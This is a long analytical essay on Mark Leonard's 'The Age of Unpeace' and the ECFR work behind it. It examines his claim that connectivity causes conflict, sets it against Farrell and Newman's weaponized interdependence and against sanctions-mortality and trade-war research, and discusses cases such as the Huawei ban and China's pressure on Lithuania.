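# Mark Leonard's "The Age of Unpeace" and the European Council on Foreign Relations on connections used as weapons

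## Where the argument came from

*The Age of Unpeace: How Connectivity Causes Conflict* is a 2021 book by the British foreign-policy writer Mark Leonard. After the Cold War, governments tied their countries together through trade, finance, travel and the internet, many of them believing that these ties would give countries less reason to fight. Leonard argues that the ties now give countries opportunities and reasons to fight, and ways to hurt one another without sending an army.

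Leonard is the director of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank he co-founded in 2007. It has offices in seven countries and, despite its name, is not an EU institution. It takes no collective positions, so its publications represent only the views of the people who wrote them.

Leonard uses "connectivity" to mean the dense links of people, goods, money, data and ideas across borders, and he treats it as more or less the same thing as globalisation. "Interdependence" is strictly a narrower term, since two countries are interdependent only when each would lose something if the links between them were cut. The losses need not be equal, and a country that would lose less has power over one that would lose more. To "weaponise" a link is to use it to pressure or harm whoever is at the other end. Leonard applies the word very loosely, to American sanctions, to Turkey's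 opening of its border with Greece to refugees, and to Russian-funded social media accounts run from Ghana and Nigeria. The sanctions work because the target depends on the dollar, while the social media accounts need only a connection.

### The belief that trade makes war pointless

The idea Leonard opposes is more than a century old. In *The Great Illusion*, the journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued against the common assumption that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power. He argued that wealth in modern economies rests on credit and commercial contract. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys the credit that gives it value and, because finance is international, also damages the conqueror's own economy. Leaving the property alone gains the conqueror nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, for example, no individual German received any Alsatian property. Angell also noted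 that Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, which he took as a sign that investors did not equate military strength with economic security.

The First World War began five years later, and Angell's name has been a byword for misplaced optimism ever since. This is a little unfair, because he wrote that war was futile, not impossible, and he thought peace depended on the public coming to understand this.

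The best-known later version of the argument comes from the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman (1996), who observed in *Turning Swords into Beef-Burgers* that no two countries with a McDonald's had ever fought a war against each other. He called this the "Golden Arches Theory of Conflict Prevention" and reasoned that a country able to support the chain has a sizeable middle class, whose members would rather queue for burgers than fight. Friedman said he was writing tongue in cheek, but he asked in earnest whether integration into the world economy might at some point permanently limit a country's capacity for making trouble. He also quoted the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who doubted that McDonald's marked any such point and expected several countries with a McDonald's to fight each other within ten years.

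Less than three years later, in 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which had McDonald's restaurants. The fact-checking site Snopes cites the Balkans as the exception that disproves the theory. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Slaughter and Shapiro (2022) concluded that commercial ties alone are not enough to prevent war, but they still supported engagement and called for deeper political and social bonds.

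Cases like these refute the strong form of the peace theory, but they do not establish Leonard's theory, since trade could fail to prevent wars without causing any. Leonard keeps much of Angell's premise. He agrees that war between great powers has become too destructive to contemplate, mainly because of nuclear weapons, and that nobody wants to lose the gains from trade. But he thinks rivalry moves into the links between countries, where fighting is less destructive, instead of fading.

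### Leonard's change of mind

Leonard once held the opposite view. His mother was born in 1944 while her German Jewish parents were hiding in a French convent, and being evacuated as a child in the Second World War made his father a conscientious objector. Leonard grew up in Brussels and came to believe that European integration had spared his own generation such experiences. He later described his 2005 book, *Why Europe Will Run the 21st Century*, as a "love letter" to that project. He now calls its title absurd because, he argues, no single power can run a world whose main feature is loss of control, but he does not take back his praise for the European ideal.

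Leonard had put his doubts in print by 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea in March of that year, Krastev and Leonard's *The New European Disorder* described a world in which economic interdependence was a source of insecurity. In August, as Western sanctions on Russia mounted and Moscow seemed about to move against McDonald's, Leonard (2014) argued against the Golden Arches theory in *Clashes with Russia point to globalisation's end*. He saw free trade giving way to economic warfare, global institutions to rival clubs of states, and the single internet to national ones, and he coined the word "splinterdependence" to describe this. He credited the strategist Edward Luttwak with predicting after the Cold War that states would go on fighting, but with capital in place of firepower. Leonard ended the column by claiming that interdependence had once helped to end conflict but was now creating it.

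That sentence is close to the thesis of the 2021 book, but the evidence in the column mostly concerns how states were fighting. It includes little about why they were fighting, apart from a remark on the origins of the Ukraine crisis.

### "Connectivity Wars"

In January 2016 Leonard expanded the column into ECFR's *Connectivity Wars*, a collection of 23 essays that he edited and introduced. It opens with Turkey shooting down a Russian fighter jet in November 2015. Crowds stoned the Turkish embassy in Moscow, and a television host compared the incident to the assassination that set off the First World War. Vladimir Putin responded with a decree that stopped imports of Turkish fruit and vegetables, banned charter flights and the sale of package holidays, and ended visa-free travel. Leonard saw such measures as the typical form of modern conflict between states.

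Leonard conceded that sanctions are ancient, but he answered the charge of exaggeration by pointing to "hyper-connectivity". In the Cold War few economic links crossed the Iron Curtain, so there was little to cut. By 2016 nearly every country was part of one economy. States that would neither risk nuclear war nor give up the benefits of trade had started to attack each other by disrupting the links between them. Leonard called this "Mutually Assured Disruption", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. In his account, a state gained an advantage by making a rival depend on it more than it depended on the rival.

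The collection divides the fighting into three battlegrounds. The first is economic warfare, which covers sanctions, boycotts, currency policy and migration. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill had counted more than 75 attempts since the 1950s to use movements of people as a political weapon. The second is international institutions. States block the ones they dislike and build exclusive ones, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China promoted, or the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that left China out. The third is infrastructure, physical and digital. Leonard saw China's "One Belt, One Road" programme of railways, ports and pipelines as a wheel with Beijing at the hub. He thought it would let China reward countries that respected it and punish those that did not. He also saw the internet breaking up along national lines, as governments from Australia to Vietnam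 required companies to store certain data inside the country.

Leonard then named seven types of power, a "new G7":

| Type of power | Holder | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | United States | The dollar's role as reserve currency, backed by huge fines on banks that break US sanctions |
| Regulatory | European Union | A market so large that foreign firms accept EU standards to enter it |
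| Construction | China | Roads, railways and pipelines across Eurasia, and new institutions to pay for them |
| Migration | Turkey | Control over the movement of refugees to Europe |
| Spoiler | Russia | Gas cut-offs, cyber attacks, disinformation, obstruction of international bodies |
| Energy | Saudi Arabia | Some 10 million barrels of oil a day |
| People's power | No state | Hacking, boycotts and campaigns to make investors sell their shares |

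The list is suggestive rather than systematic. Most entries describe an asset, but "spoiler" describes a way of behaving. Leonard also expected Russia's shrinking share of the world economy to limit what it could do as a spoiler.

Several contributors to the ECFR volume are more cautious than Leonard is in his introduction. Clara Portela, a specialist in sanctions, showed that until 2010 the EU's measures were mostly visa bans, asset freezes and arms embargoes, that they seldom succeeded, and that there was little sign the EU had meant them to force a change of policy. They cost European firms little until the oil embargo on Iran. Michael Hessel wrote about governments that intervene covertly in markets, and found that their motives were mainly economic rather than related to foreign policy. Leonard credits divestment campaigns with a "significant impact", but Atif Ansar and Ben Caldecott,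 who wrote the essay on them, expected the direct effect on oil and gas companies to be minor and the real damage to come from stigma. The word "weapon" loses its meaning if it covers everything that distorts trade, and the collection does not always avoid using it that broadly.

In the same month, a World Economic Forum council that Leonard chaired published a companion paper, *The Age of Economic Coercion* (2016). It contains a survey by Leonard and Ulrike Franke of how countries outside the West use economic pressure. Their examples include Russia banning Americans from adopting Russian children and India more than once stopping its cricket team from playing Pakistan. More importantly, the survey describes how states that fear coercion protect themselves by looking for other suppliers, trading in their own currencies and building substitute payment systems. Leonard and Franke thought this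 hedging might harm the world economy more than the coercion itself, because it gradually removes links that had benefited everyone.

### From weapons to causes

Five months after the collection came out, Britain voted to leave the European Union, and in November Donald Trump won the American presidency. Leonard writes that he felt "shipwrecked". His friends saw a struggle between open and closed societies, and he began a book defending the open ones. His research led him to ask instead whether the process that brings people together also divides them. In a magazine interview also titled *The Age of Unpeace*, he told Camblin that he could not separate the things he loved about globalisation from those that other people found hurtful and risky.

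Hayward's *New Statesman* review, *Are we living in the age of unpeace?* (2021), found the argument more compelling because Leonard had changed his mind. Readers can at least be sure that he did not want to reach this conclusion. But the dates complicate that account, because he had published the case that links serve as weapons before either vote took place. The votes instead made him realise how many people in rich countries had experienced the same links as lost jobs, crowded schools and a loss of control.

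He also changed his vocabulary. When asked whether the new conflicts are "connectivity wars", his own phrase from 2016, Leonard now answers "Sort of, but not quite". A war in the legal sense has a declaration, uniformed soldiers and a peace treaty. For the condition between war and peace, he borrowed "unpeace" from scholars of cyber conflict, particularly Lucas Kello of Oxford. The word was already associated with Kello, and the political scientist Graham Allison titled his 2018 review of Kello's book on cyber weapons *An Uneasy Unpeace*. Leonard describes the word as Anglo-Saxon, which is nearly right. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *unpeace* to the 14th century, but the Old English word was *unfriþ*, which the Bosworth Toller dictionary defines as hostilities, or being outside the king's peace.

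Leonard broadened the meaning of "unpeace" when he borrowed the term. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, defines it as rivalry that does more damage than traditional peacetime activity, such as economic sanctions, but involves no physical violence. Leonard counts sanctions among the chief weapons of unpeace, and he also includes Iran's seizure of oil tankers, which required a navy. By Kello's definition, much of what Leonard calls unpeace would therefore be ordinary peacetime activity, and some of it would be the use of force.

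Leonard needs the wide definition for his most startling claim, that connectivity conflicts kill many more people than conventional wars. His figures do not support it. He puts deaths in military conflict at just under 70,000 a year over two decades, or up to 1.4 million in total. He compares this with "hundreds of thousands" of deaths from sanctions and millions of people "harmed" by connectivity conflicts, in ways ranging from losing a job to losing a home. In the interview with Camblin, he conceded that he had wanted a total for those killed or harmed each year but had found it hard to compare such different things. The book also said that conventional war had not happened in Europe since 1945. This ignored the wars in Yugoslavia, and Russia invaded Ukraine within months of the book's publication.

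Leonard's central claim, which does not depend on the death toll, is that "it is connectivity itself that drives us apart". He presents this as his own addition. Others had already said that connectivity can serve good or ill, that interdependence does not always stop wars, and that states have weaponised it. (The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of "weaponized interdependence" in 2019.) In the 2016 introduction, the power struggles of an earlier age "persist" in a new form, in which states that are already hostile use their links as weapons. In the 2021 book, the links also help to produce the hostility, because they change how people and countries see their identity and their interests.

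The 2014 column and the 2016 introduction both hint at this. They trace the Ukraine crisis to a collision between two plans for integration, the EU's Eastern Partnership and Russia's Eurasian union, so the attempt to build links was itself the source of the quarrel. In the book, Leonard turns that case into a general rule, though a more modest one than the subtitle suggests. He still says the root causes of tension between countries are fear, greed and the desire for power or status, and that connectivity can enhance them all. To make his case, he has to show that more connection increases hostility between countries and does not only change how they act on it.

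## How connections are said to cause conflict

Leonard argues in three steps that connectivity gives countries the opportunity to fight, reasons to fight and weapons to fight with. The steps do not all support the same conclusion. Links between countries might fail to stop them fighting. They might change how countries fight, so that a government bans a rival's phone maker where it might once have sent a gunboat. Or they might create quarrels that would not otherwise exist. Leonard's subtitle, *How Connectivity Causes Conflict*, commits him to the last of these claims, which he supports mostly with the reasons to fight that connectivity gives countries.

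Relations between the United States and China make a good test, because Leonard said they were his main subject. He said this in a debate at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, a few months after the book came out. The transcript is titled *The Cost of Global Integration*.

### Opportunity

The world has 64 million kilometres of highways, 2 million of pipelines, 1.2 million of railways and 750,000 of undersea internet cables, but only 250,000 kilometres of international borders. Leonard uses these figures to show how far the links between countries exceed their borders, though the comparison exaggerates this because most roads never go near a border. Each link lets people trade and learn from one another, but also meddle in each other's affairs, compare themselves with others and copy them.

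Links also make conflict easier. Leonard told Chatham House that the West and the Soviet Union had few links to cut, so they competed through the nuclear arms race and proxy wars. Governments that share supply chains and payment systems have many more options short of war, and Leonard expects them to use these easier options more often.

This account plausibly explains why low-level hostility might become more frequent among countries that already dislike each other, but it does not explain the dislike. Leonard accepts that an opportunity for conflict need not lead to conflict. Hostility can also be costly. Leonard compares great-power politics to a loveless marriage in which the couple cannot afford to divorce, and America and China would both lose heavily from a complete break.

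### Reasons

Leonard gives three reasons why connected people become more hostile. The first is polarisation. Digital media sort people into like-minded groups that put identity at the centre of politics and no longer share the same facts. The second is envy. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote in the nineteenth century that travel and trade were creating an "age of comparison", but Leonard thinks social media have turned comparison from an abstract battle of ideas into a wearing daily routine. People who once compared their lives with those of their neighbours or parents now look to the most privileged people in the world, whose online lives may be partly fictional. Governments compare themselves too, and Leonard mentions the daily charts that ranked countries during the Covid pandemic.

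The third reason is loss of control. Mobile capital, algorithms and political decisions made far away affect people who have no say in them, and some of those people vote for leaders who promise to take control back. Leonard uses this to link private resentment to relations between states. The explanation is believable for Brexit or for Donald Trump's attacks on international agreements, but it explains less well why a country would turn against one rival in particular.

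Leonard also argues that countries can come into conflict as they grow more alike. He told the interviewer Victoria Camblin that America and China got on quite well in the 1990s because they were so different. America was the largest developed country and the biggest consumer, while China was the largest developing country and the biggest producer. Western governments bet that integrating China would shrink the differences and bring harmony. The differences did shrink as China opened military bases abroad and began to develop its own technology, competing with American firms in fields from AI to driverless cars. The United States, in turn, learned from China how to protect its home market and stop foreigners from acquiring its technology.

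Leonard explains the resulting hostility with the French thinker René Girard's theory that people learn what to want by imitating others. Two people who imitate each other want the same things, so they become rivals, and the rivalry makes them even more alike. "The more similar they become, the more they hate each other", Leonard said of the two countries at Chatham House. In his view, globalisation led to conflict by making them more alike, as its supporters had wanted.

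This explanation has several problems. The United States is far more similar to Canada or Japan than to China, and gets on better with both. The Cold War superpowers had opposed economic systems and, by Leonard's own account, hardly any links, yet they had the most dangerous rivalry in history. Leonard also mentions the simpler explanation, common among foreign-policy experts, that China's rise has changed the balance of power, much as Germany's did before 1914. Trade helped China rise, so connectivity would still have contributed to the hostility, but the cause would be China's strength. An equally strong China that had grown rich in some other way might alarm Washington just as much.

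The social-media argument fits this case particularly badly. Leonard pointed out to Camblin that China does not allow its citizens to use Facebook or Twitter. Americans and Chinese therefore spend much of their time online on separate networks, which leaves less room for the envious comparison he describes.

### Weapons

Leonard has the most evidence for his third step. He lists economic warfare, competition over infrastructure, attacks through the internet, the use of migrants, and "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon. Some of his cases come from the Chinese-American rivalry. Google had worked with the Chinese phone maker Huawei for years when Washington blacklisted the company. Google then shut Huawei out of Android, and millions of people could no longer update their phones. China controls access to rare earths, and Leonard writes that during the pandemic it sent masks and vaccines to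 friendly governments while threatening to withhold supplies from critical ones.

At Chatham House, Leonard counted 98 countries that had restricted exports of medicines and protective equipment. He also described how the Belarusian ruler Alexander Lukashenko had drawn migrants from Syria and Iraq to Minsk and tried to push them into Poland and Lithuania.

A government's motives are harder to establish than its actions. France closed its border to British lorries in December 2020, officially to control Covid. Leonard counts the closure as pressure on Britain in the final stage of the Brexit talks, and France may have had both purposes. Almost any export ban or border closure hurts somebody abroad, so the harm alone doesn't show that it was meant as pressure.

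These cases show that links change the form of conflict. Links could also help create conflict through the spiral Leonard describes, in which each country answers the other's move. A company that loses its supplier has a new grievance, and so does its government. Each side then has reason to fear its dependence on the other, even if they began with only a minor dispute. This seems a better argument for the subtitle than the one about similarity, since it does not require countries to resent each other for being alike, though the spiral still starts with someone deciding to use a link as a weapon.

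### Counting the dead

Leonard's own figures do not support his claim that connectivity conflicts kill more people than conventional wars. He counts at most 1.4 million war deaths in two decades (under 70,000 a year) and "hundreds of thousands" of deaths from sanctions, the only death toll he gives for connectivity conflicts. The rest of his tally is millions of people driven from their homes, tens of millions of jobs lost in trade wars, and attempts to interfere in elections in democracies with 1.2 billion inhabitants. He also cites 65 American facilities where a single cyber attack could do catastrophic damage, which is a risk rather than a casualty figure.

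If injury, exile and unemployment count on one side of the comparison, they have to count on the other, and wars cause all three. Leonard's numbers support a more limited but still disturbing claim, that the number of people killed by sanctions may be a large fraction of the number killed in wars, with far less public attention. Even this depends on whether "hundreds of thousands" refers only to deaths. In the interview with Camblin, he used the phrase for people who had been "killed, lost their jobs, or been denied access to medicines" because of trade wars.

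Four years after the book, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) provided better evidence in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, which the United States or the EU imposed without parallel UN sanctions, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). That is about 5.6 million deaths over the decade, four times Leonard's maximum for twenty years of war.

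Rodríguez and colleagues compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, allowing for differences in income, schooling, democracy and involvement in war. The main difficulty is that governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, where more people might have died anyway. To deal with this, they gave more weight to the unsanctioned countries that most resembled sanctioned ones, and checked that mortality had not begun to rise before the sanctions started. They also used countries' votes at the United Nations, because the United States is more likely to sanction a country that votes against it, but such votes have no obvious direct effect on infant mortality. Infant mortality was about 6 per cent higher than expected in the first three years of economic sanctions and about 10 per cent higher after seven years or more.

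This partly supports Leonard's claim. Battles killed about 106,000 people a year in the same decade, less than a fifth of the estimate for sanctions. But that figure covers only people killed directly by fighting, while sanctions kill mainly through disease and deprivation. Our World in Data warns in *Deaths in armed conflicts based on where they occurred, 1989-2025* (2026) that counts of battle deaths leave out disease and starvation, which can make the toll of a war much larger. Rodríguez and colleagues cite estimates of around half a million deaths a year from war once civilian casualties are included, and conclude only that the toll of sanctions is similar to that of war.

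Other researchers give reasons for caution even about this. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) pointed out that Iran has been under some of the world's longest and most extensive sanctions without a clear corresponding break in life expectancy. He thinks Iran's health system may have absorbed or delayed the harm, since people did have trouble getting and paying for medicines. The Brookings Institution's *Revisiting the evidence* rejected the method behind an earlier estimate, also co-written by Weisbrot, that American sanctions had killed more than 40,000 Venezuelans in 2017 and 2018. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023) reviewed the literature in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* and found only one study that used quasi-experimental methods, which are designed to separate cause from coincidence. The 2025 study is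 a clear advance on that literature, but its total is still an estimate from observational data.

It also covers only sanctions, one of Leonard's weapons, so it can't be used to estimate how many people die because of cyber attacks or trade wars. American sanctions accounted for most of the measurable effect. The researchers found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, though they could not rule one out. Even a large death toll would not show what started the dispute.

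### Objections at Chatham House

Two of Leonard's foreign-policy colleagues questioned him at Chatham House. One of them, Hans Kundnani, who directed the institute's Europe programme and had once worked at ECFR, complained that Leonard used "connectivity", "interdependence" and "globalisation" almost interchangeably and never really defined them. He also found "weaponisation" an emotive word. It is unclear how weaponisation differs from a country pursuing its interests in an interdependent world. Governments seem to use the word for their rivals' behaviour and a nicer one for their own.

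Leonard agreed that he used "connectivity" and "weaponisation" loosely. He preferred "connectivity" because he thought the digital revolution had changed the nature of the links. By "weaponisation" he meant using a link as an instrument, for anything from political influence to attack. He did not mean the word as a criticism, and thought the EU should be willing to weaponise links too. This breadth weakens his thesis, because if every use of a link for advantage counts as a weapon, more links will bring more weaponisation almost by definition.

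Kundnani also argued that it is possible to tell good interdependence from bad. He drew on the economist Dani Rodrik, who distinguishes the moderate globalisation of the Cold War decades from the "hyper-globalisation" that followed. On this view, openness comes in degrees, and a country can treat goods, capital and people differently. One test, also from Rodrik, is whether a link strengthens or undermines democracy.

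Leonard replied that the distinction is easy in theory. He would have put the EU on the good side, since parliaments had passed its laws and its members had grown richer, yet 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave. People can see the same interdependence in radically different ways, he argued, so he preferred to distinguish between managed and unmanaged togetherness. He gave the example of migration to Britain from the EU. The government had told people to expect 13,000 newcomers, and 1.5 million arrived. It did not know where they had gone and sent no extra money for schools or hospitals, whereas Belgium and Germany require new residents to register locally. Leonard meant this as an answer to Kundnani, but it supports Kundnani's side more than his own. If a register and more school places would have eased the resentment, much of the fault lay with how the government handled the link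 rather than with "connectivity itself".

Leslie Vinjamuri, who directed the institute's programme on the United States and the Americas, asked for a baseline and some measures. She said unpeace had been a daily reality for people subjected to empire long before the internet. Leonard answered that the number and intensity of today's links are new, although he sees a parallel in the period from 1850 to 1914. He added that the humiliation once felt in the colonies had now reached the former imperial powers, where Boris Johnson could describe the date of the Brexit referendum as an independence day. With this clever observation he partly conceded her point, because it implies that unpeace is an old condition that now affects new groups of people.

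Leonard and Vinjamuri disagreed most sharply about perceptions. Leonard maintained that what people perceive is real for them, and that once nobody is starving, inequality does most of its damage by making people compare themselves with others. He said that nobody had "really lost out" from globalisation in absolute terms, which is hard to reconcile with his book's account of jobs moving abroad and wages under pressure. Vinjamuri did not deny that feelings matter, but asked whether people in small-town Nebraska worry more about prosperous Chinese in Beijing or about the family across town with a big house and two cars. She guessed the family across town, and thought that data could settle the question. Leonard, who later jokingly called his own work "evidence-free", allowed that she might be right about daily life, but said that the shift of power away from the West formed the background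 to such resentments.

Elena Lazarou, a member of the audience who works on Latin America as well as Europe, said that people in Latin America have complained for decades of too few links between countries. She said this lack of links slows growth and worsens inequality, and so leads to conflict. She asked Leonard how much interdependence a region should have and also asked about global institutions. He answered only the question about institutions.

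Press reviews were gentler. In the *New Statesman*, Hayward thought that Leonard had captured the trends of the past decade "adroitly", and complained mainly that the shift from memoir to analysis could be jarring. He did not ask whether connections had caused the conflicts or only served as tools in them.

### What the statistics show

Political scientists and economists have studied trade and war statistically for decades, usually by comparing pairs of countries year by year. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found that pairs that traded more had fewer military disputes from 1950 to 1985. In *Economic Interdependence*, Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that very extensive trade ties went with more disputes from 1870 to 1938. So the theory that trade promotes peace has support, but not in every period.

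*Make Trade Not War?*, by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008), found that in data for 1950 to 2000, trade between two countries lowered the risk of war between them, while openness to trade with the rest of the world raised it. Two countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose from a war. But a country that trades with the whole world can replace any single partner more easily, so it loses less from a war with that partner.

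This finding comes closest to supporting Leonard, since it means that globalisation can make some wars more likely. But the reason is cost, as in his argument about opportunity, rather than envy or resemblance. For America and China, it suggests that their trade with each other restrains them, and that finding other suppliers would weaken that restraint.

None of these studies tests Leonard's whole theory, because they count military clashes and he is mostly concerned with sanctions, hacking and border closures. A test would need a record of such measures over many years, including years when countries had fewer links. To support the theory, the record would have to show that well-connected pairs of countries use these measures against each other more often than less connected pairs with similar power and past disputes. Leonard offers examples, nearly all of them cases where something went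 wrong.

### War returns

Leonard wrote in 2021 that conventional wars had "all but disappeared". In a talk at Chatham House before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he still described a golden age of peace between great powers, and he also mentioned the sanctions the West hoped would deter an invasion.

More people died in battle in 2022 than in any year since 1984, according to Obermeier, Strand and Berry (2023), in *Trends in state-based armed conflict, 1946–2022*. The war in Ethiopia killed more than 100,000 people, more than the war in Ukraine. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is more than Leonard's yearly average for all wars together. Organised violence of every kind killed about 244,600 people that year. The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the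 most since records began in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, noted that several were old border disputes that had turned violent.

Leonard's average described the two decades before 2021, so later wars do not make it wrong, but they do undermine the argument he based on it. He argued that connectivity conflicts were becoming "the other means" of politics because war cost too much, but Russia used cyber attacks and artillery together when it invaded Ukraine. The invasion is also another case in which economic links did not prevent a war.

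Leonard's claim can still be defended in a narrower form, in which nuclear-armed powers avoid fighting each other directly and use their links instead. Western governments did respond to the invasion of Ukraine with sanctions rather than their own troops. But Vinjamuri had already pointed to an older explanation for such restraint, the "stability-instability paradox", which is what Cold War scholars called the way nuclear deadlock between the superpowers left room for smaller and proxy wars. That explanation doesn't depend on supply chains or the internet, and it allows for a conventional war in Ukraine. The restraint has limits even between nuclear powers, since Uppsala University includes India and Pakistan among the states that fought each other in 2025.

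In *Mark Leonard Says More*, a Project Syndicate interview after Russia invaded Ukraine, Leonard said that the West had been right to impose tough sanctions on Russia, even though he had earlier warned about such weapons. He added that people should worry about the sanctions' long-term effects.

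## How control of technology and networks becomes power

Leonard argues that connections work as weapons because some countries are better placed than others to use them. He thinks the world is closer to "an uneven and mountainous network" than to the flat world Thomas Friedman said globalisation had created. In this network, some countries sit where many links meet and can cut others off.

Leonard conflates two kinds of inequality. The simpler one is unequal dependence between two partners, which he described in 2016. If a country sends 40 per cent of its exports to a neighbour that sends only 2 per cent of its own back, the country has much more to lose from a break in trade. Leonard wrote in the ECFR essay that if all roads lead to Rome, it is best to become Rome. In a 2023 podcast, he said Russia had been able to blackmail Europe over gas because the relationship was too one-sided, and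 that the solution was to have more suppliers.

Inequality also comes from a country's position in a network. People join a payment system or a phone platform because others already use it, and each new user makes it more useful to the next. Economists call this a network externality. Traffic gathers at a few hubs. A country that distrusts whoever controls a hub can't avoid the hub by switching partners, because the others use it too.

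### Chokepoints and watchtowers

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman summarised their theory of weaponized interdependence in Lawfare's *Introducing a New Paper on “Weaponized Interdependence”* (2019). The theory is about networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In many worldwide networks, a few nodes become far more important than the rest. Payments in dollars, for example, go through a very small number of American institutions.

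A government that controls such a hub can shut an opponent out of the network, or threaten to, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from whatever passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

Cutting others off from a network and spying on them through it both require a hub that is hard to avoid, a government with legal authority over whoever runs the hub, and institutions that can use this authority. To cut someone off, the government needs a body like the US Treasury's sanctions office, which can punish banks that keep serving a banned customer. To spy, it needs agencies that can obtain the data, and targets who keep using the hub. The two uses can therefore conflict, because a country that has been cut off no longer sends data through the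 network.

Few governments meet these conditions. On Lawfare, Farrell and Newman judged the EU's common institutions too underdeveloped. They thought China controlled few important hubs and had to use access to its home market as an imperfect substitute. The political scientist Daniel Drezner writes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that even the United States made little use of financial sanctions until long after it had become central to world finance. Treasury officials at first resisted sanctions as counterproductive and were later surprised by how powerful they were. The delay may have helped the United States, because a hub looks safer to join when nobody has yet used it as a weapon.

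Drezner lists a 2016 essay by Leonard among the theory's forerunners. Farrell is a member of ECFR's council, and Leonard interviewed him for ECFR's *Hidden empire* podcast.

Leonard's account is broader but less exact. It includes states that control no hub, such as Iran, which can block shipping routes, and it tries to explain why countries become hostile. But it gives America's control of the dollar and China's manufacture of medical supplies as examples of the same power over hubs. A mask factory is a supplier, and a buyer with some time and money can open another one, whereas replacing the dollar would mean persuading most of the world's banks to switch together. Drezner found that fears of China exploiting its place in medical supply chains had been exaggerated, and complained that commentators now describe "anything and everything" as weaponised.

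### Google and Huawei

Leonard's best technological example is the American ban on Huawei. He tells it in two sentences, but the details matter.

Huawei depended on Google more than Google depended on Huawei. Its phones ran on Google's Android system, and buyers outside China expected them to include Google's maps, email and app store. Google gained users from Huawei's phones but could also reach people through Samsung and many other manufacturers. The US government broke the link in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with technology without a licence. Google complied because it is an American firm.

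Leonard overstates the effect when he writes that Huawei lost Android and its customers lost their updates. Android's core is open source, so Huawei could keep using it, and temporary licences let Google keep updating existing phones until August 2020. Huawei's new models came without Google's apps and services, which made them hard to sell in Europe but mattered little in China, which blocks most of Google's services. Google lost a large distributor, and American chip companies lost a large customer.

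Washington did more damage with another chokepoint. In 2020 it tightened the foreign direct product rule, which lets it ban exports from other countries if the goods rely on American technology. The Taiwanese factories that made Huawei's best chips used American equipment, so they had to stop supplying Huawei. The company's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, according to its annual reports, though part of the fall came from selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

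Huawei then replaced much of what it had lost. It developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and in 2023 released a phone with an advanced chip from a Chinese factory. By 2024 its revenue was back to 862 billion yuan. It recovered mainly in China, and its chips still lagged behind the best Taiwanese ones. The ban hurt Huawei badly for several years but left China with a phone maker that depends much less on America.

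The dispute was also about surveillance, because Huawei also makes equipment for 5G mobile networks. Farrell and Newman wrote on Lawfare that American intelligence officials saw the company as a Trojan horse that would reshape the world's communications to favour Chinese over American spying. The Trump administration threatened to share less intelligence with allies that let Huawei into their networks. Drezner called the results mixed, largely because Huawei's equipment was already so deeply embedded.

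### Three empires and everyone else

Leonard believes that only the United States, China and the European Union can influence the whole network, and he calls them "empires of connectivity". In a 2022 podcast, The China Project's *The crucible of connectivity*, he argued that the United States concentrates on the hubs of a network, the EU on the rules that each node follows, and China on the relationships between nodes.

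Leonard calls Washington the "gatekeeper power". It decides who may use the network and mines the data that flows through it. These two tools are the same as Farrell and Newman's two effects. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury worked out how to use the financial system against terrorists' funding. It later used similar methods against North Korea, Iran and Russia. In the ECFR essay, Leonard quoted the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who compared these sanctions to a "precision-guided munition".

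The American government acquired its power over data partly on purpose. Farrell and Newman cite a former National Security Agency employee who said the government quietly encouraged telecoms companies to route more international traffic through American switches. Leonard adds that Americans had very different reasons to want an open network centred on their country. Silicon Valley wanted customers, diplomats wanted to spread liberal ideas, and the CIA wanted to eavesdrop.

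Leonard calls Brussels the "rule-making power". Countries that join the EU must adopt some 80,000 pages of law, and foreign companies follow many of the same rules to keep access to its market, which is known as the "Brussels effect". Leonard's examples include the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, who fined Google more than €8 billion in total and ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. Some governments copy EU rules without such pressure. Leonard's *A Connected World Is Tearing Us Apart* lists Japan, Kenya and Brazil as having copied the EU's data protection law. But he also told Chatham House that a backlash against European rules, an "anti-Brussels effect", had become just as powerful.

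Leonard calls Beijing the "relational power". He took this idea from Chinese scholars, particularly Qin Yaqing, who draws on Confucian and Taoist thought to argue that international politics consists more of relationships than of separate states. Another scholar, Zheng Yongnian, explained Chinese politics to Leonard through Beijing's ring roads, with the Communist Party on the innermost ring, the government on the next and the National People's Congress on the third. Leonard sees a similar hierarchy in China's foreign policy, in which countries earn benefits through closeness and loyalty. He told The China Project that many people regard the Belt and Road programme as a modern version of the old tributary system, in which neighbouring rulers paid their respects to the emperor. The host, Kaiser Kuo, called this "a point we could debate". Many governments without a Confucian tradition also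 reward their friends and punish their critics.

China used its position against Lithuania in 2021. When Lithuania strengthened its ties with Taiwan, Leonard writes, China stopped importing Lithuanian goods and pressed other European businesses to do the same. The pressure on other businesses mattered more, because Lithuania sold very little to China directly.

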